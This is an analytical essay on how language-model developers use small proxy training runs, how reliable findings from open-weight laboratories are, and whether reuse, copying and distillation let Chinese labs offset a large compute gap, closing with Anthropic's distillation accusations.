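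Small models need especially careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tried to fit a scaling law to the best ones. They could not get a usable fit with four or 16 combinations of settings at each size. A clear pattern appeared with 64, but an accurate fit required 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of random settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

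They then applied their method to a question that had taken the field almost three years to settle: whether a network should normalize its internal values before or after each block. For about the cost of five training runs of a billion-parameter model, they reached the accepted answer, that normalizing before is better. But when they fitted the two designs separately and extended the curves beyond the sizes they had tested, the curves predicted that normalizing afterwards would eventually perform better. Lourie and colleagues prefer to trust the curves near the data and to consider how hard each design was to tune. That is sensible, but it means that even a careful small-scale study can require judgement.

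### Starting from a published checkpoint

A developer can test data for mid-training by taking an intermediate checkpoint of a fully open model, training two copies briefly on different data, and comparing them. Training one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion more tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about $930 at the prices above. Pretraining that model from scratch on 6 trillion tokens would cost 600 times as much.

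This also makes some tests practical at full size. Mid-training used about 1% of the training budget for Olmo 3, so Ai2 could try a whole mid-training mixture on a full-size model without repeating the other 99%. Marin combines such branches with a ladder. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* shows fits for different learning rates and data mixtures on small Delphi models, and the reader can check these fits against larger runs that were not used to make them.

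The method works only for choices that come late in training. Developers can't use a checkpoint to test different pretraining data from the beginning, and changing the design of the network usually means starting again. Most open-weight developers also publish only finished weights. The learning rate has usually fallen close to zero by the end of training, so these weights are a worse starting point than a checkpoint from the middle of the run.

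### When the ranking reverses

Small changes in training settings can change which dataset performs better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the web dataset DCLM with a version that had more of the duplicate text removed, training a 125-million-parameter model on each. DCLM was better at one ordinary learning rate, but the other version was better at a slightly higher one. A developer will tune the final model for whichever dataset it chooses, so it needs to know which dataset is best after tuning. DataDecide does not test this, because its models of the same size all used the same settings.

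A rough calculation shows how the reversal can happen. If g is the direction in which a dataset pushes the weights, v is the same for the text used to test the model, and η is the learning rate, one training step changes the test loss by about

−η (v · g) + ½ η² (gᵀ H g)

where H describes how sharply the loss curves. At a very low learning rate the η² term almost vanishes, and the better dataset is the one that pushes the weights in a more useful direction. At higher rates the curvature can outweigh this difference. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest comparing datasets at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. The small models learn little, but their ranking of 23 datasets then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking of carefully tuned models with 1 billion parameters. That is a cheap fix, though Wang and colleagues did not test it on anything larger.

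The ranking of optimizers can also change with model size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that Lion and Signum, two optimizers that use only the sign of each update, can beat AdamW when training small models with large batches, but lose this advantage in a model with 720 million parameters.

### Abilities that small models do not have

Some abilities are so weak in small models that no choice of settings will help. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) notes that very small proxies become inaccurate when a developer wants to improve mathematics and programming as well as general knowledge. Medium-sized proxies are more accurate, but many research institutes can't afford them.

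Scores on particular tasks also don't always improve smoothly with pretraining loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing results and found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. This may not matter much for a change in architecture, because models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss. But models trained on different data can have the same loss on web text and very different skill at programming, so data for difficult skills needs larger tests than most architectural choices do.

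A problem may also not appear until a later stage of training, as Alibaba found when it removed position signals from its model. A ladder of base models would have missed that problem, however large the models were.

### Reinforcement learning and agents

Post-training is harder to test cheaply. Even in supervised fine-tuning, differences between recipes may be too small for one run to detect. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) compares many ways of combining training examples for a 7-billion-parameter model. The largest difference was −0.062, but two repeats under the same conditions gave +0.010 and −0.015, so there was probably no real effect. Doubling the data for one skill did make a measurable difference.

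In reinforcement learning, a developer has to predict both how fast a method improves the model and where the improvement will stop. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the share of problems solved, R, with this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, C is the compute spent so far, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is zero and B is one for two methods. The first has a ceiling of 52% and reaches half of that in 1,000 chip-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 61% and needs 2,000. After 1,000 chip-hours, the first method leads 26% to 20%. The second catches up at about 4,800 chip-hours and leads 54% to 49% by 16,000, so a developer who stopped both tests at 1,000 would choose the method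 that does worse in a long run.

Khatri and colleagues found this kind of reversal among real methods. They also found that doing the network's last calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The study took more than 400,000 chip-hours. Single experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model took up to 16,000 chip-hours, more than 100 times as many as the $270 pretraining test, and used newer chips.

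Their forecasts were accurate but did not reach very far. For the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and predicted the next 50,000. That is only a doubling of compute, while Delphi predicted pretraining loss across a 300-fold increase. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that even a doubling can be hard to predict. It extends two runs to nearly twice the compute used for fitting. The model trained on mathematics kept improving at a steady rate, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. The early results did not make clear which run would level off.

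Forecasts across larger increases in compute may be possible. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used smaller runs to accurately predict runs with up to 100 times more compute. But they trained programs to play two computer games, and nobody has shown that the same approach works for language models.

A more basic problem in agent training is that a small model may fail a long programming task on every attempt. Every answer's advantage in GRPO is then zero, and the model learns nothing from that task. A developer can make the tasks easier or reward partial progress, but then it is no longer testing the task it cares about. To compare methods on long tasks, the developer needs a model that sometimes succeeds at them.

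### Decisions that still need large experiments

Small runs alone can't account for all the compute used in experiments. Ai2 used 2.79 million chip-hours on experiments and failed runs for Olmo 3's pretraining. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 135 chip-hours, so that is enough for more than 20,000 such runs. Ai2 is unlikely to have done nearly that many, so larger tests and failed runs presumably used most of the time.

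The evidence supports using proxy runs to make an initial choice among datasets, and to select data mixtures, learning rates and many changes to the network. A developer still needs larger runs to find out whether a new optimizer stays stable, whether a new kind of attention still works on long inputs after post-training, and which data improves performance on difficult mathematics. For reinforcement learning and agents, a developer needs long runs on a capable model almost from the start.

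How much a follower saves by using another developer's published result depends on what the test would cost to repeat. A result from a 150-million-parameter model saves very little, since the follower can repeat the test for a few dollars. A comparison at tens of billions of parameters, like the one Moonshot ran for Kimi Linear, can save it an experiment that it might not be able to afford. Closed laboratories can run cheap tests too. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for example, describes a framework for making pretraining decisions from smaller models. Proxy runs therefore lower costs for everyone, and open-weight developers gain an advantage only if they can avoid more of the large tests than their richer competitors do.

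## Is research from a smaller open ecosystem less noisy and more reliable?

A research result is noisy if it depends heavily on chance, such as a lucky random seed. The third claim about open development is that a few developers who use each other's findings to train real models publish fewer noisy results, and catch more of them, than a large field of researchers who never use their own papers to build anything expensive. This is best treated as a hypothesis. Lambert comes closest to stating it when he argues that Chinese laboratories' detailed reports make ideas less risky for their competitors to try. But his argument is about cost, and he does not say the reports are right more often than other research. He also cites the open-source saying that every bug is easy to find if enough people look, which would favour a large community over a small one.

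Research from a smaller open ecosystem could be less noisy and more reliable for three reasons. When fewer teams test the same idea, fewer will get a good result by luck. A developer about to spend millions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to check the findings it builds on. And a competitor that adopts a published design tests it again.

### Fewer teams and fewer lucky results

In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis published *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, which includes a formula for a field where several teams test the same question independently. If at least one of n teams reports a positive result, the probability that the finding is true is

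P = R(1 − β^n) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)^n − Rβ^n)

R is the ratio of ideas that work to ideas that don't, among those the teams test. α is the chance that a test makes a useless idea look good, and β is the chance that it misses one that works.

Suppose R is 0.1, α is 0.05 and β is 0.2. Out of 1,100 ideas, 100 work and 1,000 don't. A single team gets positive results for 80 of the ideas that work and 50 of those that don't, so 80 of its 130 positive results, or 62%, are true. If ten teams each test every idea, almost all the ideas that work will get a positive result from at least one team, but so will about 401 of those that don't. Only 20% of the reported findings are then true.

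| Teams testing each idea | Findings that are true, R = 0.1 | Findings that are true, R = 1 | R = 0.1, after another team confirms the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 94% | 96% |
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 94% |
| 5 | 31% | 82% | 88% |
| 10 | 20% | 71% | 80% |

The last column shows the effect of replication, which the formula leaves out. A good idea passes a new test with the same error rates 80% of the time and a bad one passes 5% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the idea is good by 16. Even with ten teams, one successful replication raises the share of findings that are true from 20% to 80%.

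The ten teams could also check each other if they all published their failures. A bad idea would appear to work for three or more of them only about 1% of the time. A finding that at least three teams reported would therefore be true about 90% of the time, compared with 62% for a finding from a single team. Extra teams make the published record worse mainly when they don't publish their negative results.

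The result also depends on R, which nobody knows for language models. Lambert told Turing Post, an AI newsletter, that a great many things in AI work if the researcher sets up the optimization properly. If half of all tested ideas are good (R = 1), the problem is much smaller, and going from one team to ten lowers the share of true findings from 94% to 71%.

Reducing the number of companies may not reduce n, because n is the number of tests. A company that tries ten versions of an idea on small models and reports the best one has the same problem as ten teams that try one version each. Developers do thousands of proxy runs, so even one company has many chances to get a lucky result.

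The open ecosystem is small if it includes only the companies that train large models from scratch, but far more people do research with those models. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports on WIRED's analysis of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Llama was central to more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and more than 60 papers with American authors used Qwen.

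### Betting a model on a published result

New optimizers are a good test of whether developers with money at stake are harder to fool. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang) lists ten optimizers whose inventors claimed they trained models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW. Eight of the claims were for exactly twice the speed. When the Stanford team tuned every optimizer separately, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

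The exaggeration came more from poor tuning than from luck. Several of the earlier papers compared their optimizer with AdamW at the learning rate in the published GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters by changing only the learning rate, so a new optimizer's claimed twofold speedup could come entirely from comparing it with a badly tuned AdamW.

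Giving both optimizers the same settings is also unfair, because the best weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each step, is about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing optimizers partway through training can also mislead researchers, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls. Many teams can share these biases. The Ioannidis formula covers only random errors, and having fewer teams would not have corrected a baseline that everyone copied.

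Most companies that train large models did not adopt these optimizers. When Wen and colleagues wrote their paper, the notable exception was Moonshot, which used Muon. Zhipu and Alibaba later used it too. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, since companies with a large model at stake ignored most of the claims that turned out to be inflated. They may also have ignored them for practical reasons, such as the work of rewriting their training software.

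But Moonshot's own study of Muon was one of the papers that claimed a doubling. Moonshot tested the optimizer at about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas Ai2 trained the larger Olmo 3 model on about 170. The Stanford team's lowest figure for Muon, 1.1 times, came from a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on about 160 tokens per parameter. Moonshot's decision to use Muon was good evidence that the optimizer works, but much weaker evidence of how much compute another developer would save with it.

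A large model also combines many changes, so its success doesn't show which of them helped. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert told the podcast host Grace Shao that so much was going on in DeepSeek V4 that he suspected some of it depended on DeepSeek's own setup and wouldn't work in every model. DeepSeek had more reason to make sure V4 was good as a whole than to pay for a separate large run to test whether each part was necessary.

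Even careful re-tests can disagree. At about the same time as the Stanford study, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and Mars, above Muon. Wen and colleagues at Stanford think batch size explains most of the difference. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used 20,000 to 100,000 tokens per update, while the Stanford runs used at least 400,000. Small batches give a noisier estimate of which way to move the weights, which favours optimizers that average over many updates. The Stanford team also tried higher learning rates.

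The batch sizes probably reflect the hardware. Semenov's team seems to have trained mostly on one to eight H100 chips, and the Stanford team on Google chips roughly equivalent to 12 H100s. Each ranking may well be right for the setup that produced it. In this case a second team improved the evidence, because readers with only one ranking would have had no reason to suspect that it depended on batch size.

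### Competitors as replicators

Chinese laboratories test each other's ideas before adopting them. Lambert told Shao that these laboratories try DeepSeek's innovations and find that some don't improve their own models. The Ioannidis formula leaves out this kind of replication. But the laboratories told a visitor about these failures, and a third company that reads only published reports may never learn of them.

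A failure like this is also hard to interpret, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have different data, chips and plans for serving their models. A design that doesn't help Moonshot may still have helped DeepSeek. To find out whether the original result was wrong, someone would have to repeat it with DeepSeek's setup and unpublished data.

Adoption is a better test when several developers with different setups reach the same conclusion. Mamba, an earlier alternative to standard attention, did well on pretraining benchmarks, but Lambert told Turing Post that the text it generated wasn't good. He said researchers needed about two and a half years to fix a few settings and find a good balance with standard attention. Alibaba, Moonshot, Nvidia and Ai2 have all built hybrid models of this general kind, which would be unlikely if the design were no better than standard attention. However, MiniMax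 tried linear attention and went back to standard attention.

Adoption is weaker evidence that a design works if developers are following a leader. Interconnects describes DeepSeek as the lab that sets the technical direction in China. If four companies adopt a DeepSeek design because they trust DeepSeek, their choices add little to DeepSeek's own evidence.

Replication also conflicts with saving money. Zhipu can save the cost of testing one of Moonshot's designs by adopting it on trust, but that adds no evidence about the design, and repeating the whole comparison to get that evidence would eliminate the saving. A smaller check would probably catch a design that fails outright, but it would be much less likely to reveal that a design claimed to save 35% of the training compute really saves 10%.

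Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from MiniMax's and Zhipu's spending that other developers' findings have not replaced the two companies' own experiments. Running these experiments reduces what the companies save by building on public work, but it could make published research more reliable if many of the experiments repeat it. Nobody outside the companies knows how many do.

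Developers can't safely skip all replication, because they combine many findings in one model. If a developer adopts five unrelated findings, each with the 62% chance of being true that the formula gives for a single team, the chance that all five are true is about 9%. If another team has confirmed each finding, that chance rises to about 83%. Some false findings only waste effort, but a developer who needs all five unconfirmed findings to be true to reach a target will usually miss it.

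### When everyone uses the same model

In 2025, many researchers working on reinforcement learning for mathematics trained a Qwen2.5 model, often with GRPO, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) replaced the correct rewards with random ones, which carry no information about which answers are right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score still rose by 21.4 percentage points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

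The same random rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen and saw a 20-point gain might have learned nothing about the reward.

Random rewards can have this effect because GRPO limits how far an update can move the probability of each token. Without a limit, random pushes up and down would tend to cancel out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a limit set at 20% above the old probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never hit that limit, because it would have to reach 1.02, while a token at 0.5 hits it at 0.6. Training therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write.

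Shao and colleagues identified one such habit in the Qwen2.5-Math models, which often solve problems by writing computer code that nobody runs. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers written this way from 65% to over 90%. These models' answers are more often correct when written this way, so the score went up.

Wu and colleagues blamed contamination, meaning that Qwen's pretraining data included the test questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

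Wu and colleagues then built a test from randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which Qwen could not have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on this test. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined its performance.

The evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500 is very strong, but it is less clear that memorization explains the whole effect of random rewards. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in many ways, and Qwen's habit of writing code might help with one more than the other. Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat template, the formatting used for conversations, lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model could already reach without the template.

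*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes the contamination explanation. It reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and argues that the limit on updates makes a model more confident without necessarily making it better. QwQ comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so it is not an independent check on Qwen. The Llama results are more informative, but they conflict with the other two studies, in which random rewards did little for Llama or made it worse. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards don't consistently help and attribute the reported gains partly to flaws in the evaluation.

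Researchers were still working on the question in 2026. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on random rewards makes Qwen switch from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment on two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Both were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, but the later checkpoint gained more on average and its results varied more. The difference must therefore come from the models themselves, and a small amount of extra training was enough to cause it.

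The episode fits the hypothesis poorly, because reliance on a few models caused the problem. Alibaba publishes capable models in many sizes, including small dense ones that university researchers can afford to train. Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* reports that a growing share of AI research is based on Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. If ten teams test an idea on the same contaminated model and benchmark, their results are not independent, so a second positive result no longer multiplies the odds by 16. If useless methods pass as often as good ones, the second result adds no evidence.

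But researchers caught the mistake quickly. Shao and colleagues, who include Lambert, posted their paper in June 2025, and Wu and colleagues posted theirs a month later. Both teams could train Qwen and Llama models under the same conditions because the weights were public. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control.

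These were mostly academic experiments on small models, so they are weaker evidence of how carefully Moonshot or DeepSeek tests a design before a large run. But a company that reads the academic literature for ideas would have come across the same misleading results.

### How openness helps

These corrections were possible in large part because of openness, which is separate from the size of the ecosystem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 250 papers that needed access to model weights and more than 130 that used closed models. It sorted the research into eight kinds of use, five of which were possible only with weights, including further pretraining, compressing a model and combining models. Two others, fine-tuning and examining a model's internal workings, mostly needed weights. The eighth was prompting, and almost all the papers on closed models used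 only that.

The CSET study shows that open weights let researchers ask more kinds of questions. CSET chose the papers by how they used models and did not try to replicate their results, so the study doesn't show whether the researchers' answers are more often right.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues more directly that relying on closed models can make research less reliable. A provider can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. Between March and June 2023, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognizing prime numbers changed by up to 60%, and nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat that test on those versions of GPT-3.5. Outsiders also can't separate a closed model from the hidden instructions, filters and tools around it, so they can't easily tell why one beats another.

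Developers of closed models usually also hide the probabilities behind the models' answers. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model understands the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water" as the filling. The most probable word alone is much less informative.

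Open weights solve these problems for measuring and comparing models, but they are not always enough to explain why a model behaves as it does. Wu and colleagues had to infer from half-finished questions that Qwen had seen MATH-500, because Alibaba had published the weights but not the training data. With a fully open model, they could have searched the data. The OLMo 2 experiment depended on published intermediate checkpoints.

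Michaelov and colleagues also stress that an open model can't make up for bad study design. The optimizer researchers had full control of their models but still compared their new optimizers with a poorly tuned baseline. Openness let others find the error, and the Stanford team published its code and training runs so that others could check its work too.

### How far the evidence supports the claim

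The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a published design probably works if several developers with different data and hardware have tested it and then used it in their own large models. Hybrid attention has met that standard, and Muon has met at least a weaker version of it. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and a developer planning a budget should expect a smaller benefit than the design's original report claims.

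There is little evidence that having fewer teams makes research more reliable. The best-documented errors came from poorly tuned baselines, a contaminated test and dependence on one model family, and a smaller ecosystem could easily make all three problems worse. A larger group of developers who used different base models and published their failures would probably produce more reliable findings than the current group does.

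Nobody has directly compared the reliability of research from open developers and closed laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their experiments private, so outsiders can't tell how often their findings hold up. The two companies can repeat a test at full size more often than Zhipu can, so their results may be more reliable. For open-weight developers, unreliable findings mainly reduce the saving from shared work, because developers have to rerun experiments they could otherwise have skipped.

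## Can reuse, copying and distillation make up for having much less compute?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. Anthropic therefore spent more than twenty times the average of the two companies, though Epoch treats the gap as tenfold.

The ratio may differ for Moonshot, whose budget isn't public. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that Moonshot was hiring people to rent cloud computing and procure data centres, but job postings don't give amounts. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in July that Chinese labs seemed to have a meaningful amount of training compute, which they got by skirting American export controls.

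The spending gap is smaller for final training runs than for all development compute. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI's development compute for 2024 cost about 35 times as much as MiniMax's for the year to September 2025. OpenAI's final runs cost only about 15 times as much, because MiniMax put a larger share of its spending into final runs. For Zhipu, the two ratios were 23 and 18. The compute gap between individual models can be smaller still, at about 10 times for OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and its speculative guess for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. That guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute in post-training.

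### The lag that a tenfold shortfall should cause

A developer with less compute can reach a given capability only after better methods reduce the compute required or the developer gets more chips. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls to a third each year. A developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute would then need 2.1 years to match today's frontier, since 3 to the power of 2.1 is about 10. The best open-weight models are months behind the frontier, a shorter lag than in this example.

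Part of the puzzle disappears once the follower's own compute is allowed to grow. Let G be the shortfall, a the factor by which methods improve each year, and g the factor by which compute grows each year on both sides. The follower's effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently it is used) rises by a × g every year, and the lag is the time it takes to rise by a factor of G:

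L = ln G / ln(a × g)

OpenAI's spending on development compute was on course to rise 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025, and newer chips do more work per dollar, so it is cautious to assume that compute doubles each year. The table still assumes the threefold improvement in methods. Its last two columns show how much more efficient than closed laboratories a follower with a tenth of their compute would have to be to trail them by only six or three months.

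| Yearly growth in compute | Expected lag, tenfold shortfall | Expected lag, twentyfold shortfall | Advantage needed for a six-month lag | Advantage needed for a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 months | 33 months | 5.8 times | 7.6 times |
| Doubles | 15 months | 20 months | 4.1 times | 6.4 times |
| Quadruples | 11 months | 14 months | 2.9 times | 5.4 times |

The threefold rate is an assumption, but no plausible rate would explain such a short lag. For a tenfold compute shortfall to cause a lag of just six months, methods and compute together would have to improve a hundredfold every year. So open-weight developers probably have a three- to eightfold advantage that this calculation leaves out, or twice that if the shortfall is twentyfold.

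The needed advantage is a little smaller if the comparison includes models that closed labs hold back. The commentator scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview was about as capable as Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index by the time Moonshot published its weights in November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With a seven-month lag and compute that doubles yearly, the needed advantage falls from 4.1 to 3.5.

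### Inventing better methods

An improvement closes the gap only if closed laboratories don't get it too. In April 2026, Epoch AI applied this test to three ways a developer might compensate for having little compute: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying their innovations, and training on their models' outputs.

Scarce compute plausibly makes developers more inventive. DeepSeek had a strong incentive to find efficient methods such as its compressed attention and GRPO, and an untested idea wastes less money if it fails on a small run than on a huge one. A lab about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model may prefer methods it already trusts.

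Epoch nevertheless expects richer laboratories to invent faster, because they can test more ideas and do so at larger scales. Some inventions, including the transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models), also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, which favours laboratories that can afford those runs. Richer laboratories also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about two to one after Epoch adjusts for the cost of living. Two of the richer laboratories, OpenAI and Google, developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

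That record suggests, but doesn't prove, that the inventions required a lot of compute. Lambert once joked with Moonshot's researchers that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-class chips, and they were shocked. Ai2 used 1,024 H100s for the final run of Olmo 3.

Kimi K3 is the best recent evidence that a poorer lab can be inventive. Moonshot, quoted by Interconnects, says K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2. It credits Kimi Delta Attention, attention residuals that improve the flow of information between layers, a sparser mixture of experts in which the router picks 16 of 896 experts, and better data and training recipes. If Moonshot's earlier estimate of a 1.16-fold gain for Kimi Linear carries over, Kimi Delta Attention can account for only a little of the improvement, and the other changes would have to supply the remaining factor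 of about 2.2.

Moonshot measured its 2.5-fold gain against its own model from a year earlier, so the gain does not mean it closed a quarter of a tenfold gap. If methods across the field improve threefold a year, a company that improves 2.5-fold is roughly keeping its place. Moonshot's figure may leave out gains from post-training, so its full rate of progress could be higher. Even so, the figure is a much better explanation of why Moonshot has not fallen further behind than of how it got so close with so little compute.

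### Copying the frontier

A developer can learn about a closed laboratory's methods by hearing gossip, hiring its staff, or working backwards from what it makes public. Just knowing that an approach has worked for somebody else also helps, because a team will then put far more effort into it.

Epoch AI's April analysis gives an example from biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of DeepMind's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the compute by Epoch's rough estimate. Other developers were similarly quick to build reasoning models after OpenAI's o1. Epoch heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the basic method about two weeks after OpenAI announced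 it, though Anthropic was not short of compute.

Copying takes time, however. Even a developer that understood a new closed model on the day it came out would need a training run, which Epoch suggests might take three months. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights only 64 days after a closed model first reached the same level. Since K3.1 Pro is an existing model with more post-training, Moonshot could have borrowed an idea or two from that closed model late in the process, but it must have done most of the work before that model came out.

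Epoch's main objection is that richer laboratories copy too. They read academic papers and technical reports from open-weight developers, and they hire researchers from universities and smaller companies. Copying is easier for them in one respect, because DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their designs in detail while OpenAI and Anthropic describe very little.

Lambert accepts that closed laboratories read this work but argues in *How open model ecosystems compound* that they gain less from it because they are some months ahead. A laboratory that has already tried a design learns little from a report recommending it, while Zhipu, which is close behind Moonshot and has similar problems, can use the report immediately. Lambert's argument is persuasive for ideas the leaders have already had, but it doesn't apply to ideas that are new to everyone, as Kimi Delta Attention may have been.

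The same saving is also a larger share of a poorer developer's budget. If a published comparison saved its readers a $10 million experiment, that would be 7% of what MiniMax spent on development compute in a year but only 0.2% of OpenAI's total for 2024. OpenAI would also save less than the full $10 million, because it would still have to test the design at its own, larger scale.

Spillovers probably help open-weight developers more than closed ones, but not enough to make up for a tenfold gap in resources. Epoch cites an estimate from economics that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value doesn't measure compute, but this effect is far smaller than a company would need to compete with a tenth of the resources. MiniMax's and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments also suggests that spillovers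 don't save that much.

### What distillation can do

In distillation, a student model learns directly from a teacher model's answers, which makes it different from copying a method. In the original form, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. A competitor usually sees only the finished text, so it trains on that.

Distillation worked well for DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 project. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, the examples came to about 4 billion tokens. One pass through that much text with a 32-billion-parameter model takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which would cost about $1,700 on H800 chips at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. This excludes the cost of producing the examples and of pretraining Qwen, which Alibaba had already paid for.

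| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

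From these scores, Epoch AI infers that distillation replaced several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA and hundreds of times or more on MATH. The gap between these estimates is a reason for caution. Some Qwen2.5 models had memorized many MATH questions, so their MATH scores are a poor measure of what they learned from R1.

Evidence from broader sets of tests suggests a smaller gain. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models may be several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models often do much worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. Overall, Epoch guesses that distillation can cut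 compute several-fold but not tenfold.

The table also shows that shrinking the student model hurts its performance most on the hardest problems. From the 32-billion-parameter model to the 1.5-billion one, the MATH score falls by about a tenth, while the score on the harder AIME falls by more than half. This matters less for Moonshot, because Kimi K3 isn't small. scaling01 cites a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor which implies that Claude Opus models have around 1.5 trillion parameters, roughly half as many as K3.

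Imitation also can't replace reinforcement learning entirely. To work through long tasks, a model needs to practise them and learn from its own mistakes, so its developer still has to build the practice environments and pay for the training. And a closed laboratory can withhold its best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so that competitors have only weaker models to imitate.

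### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

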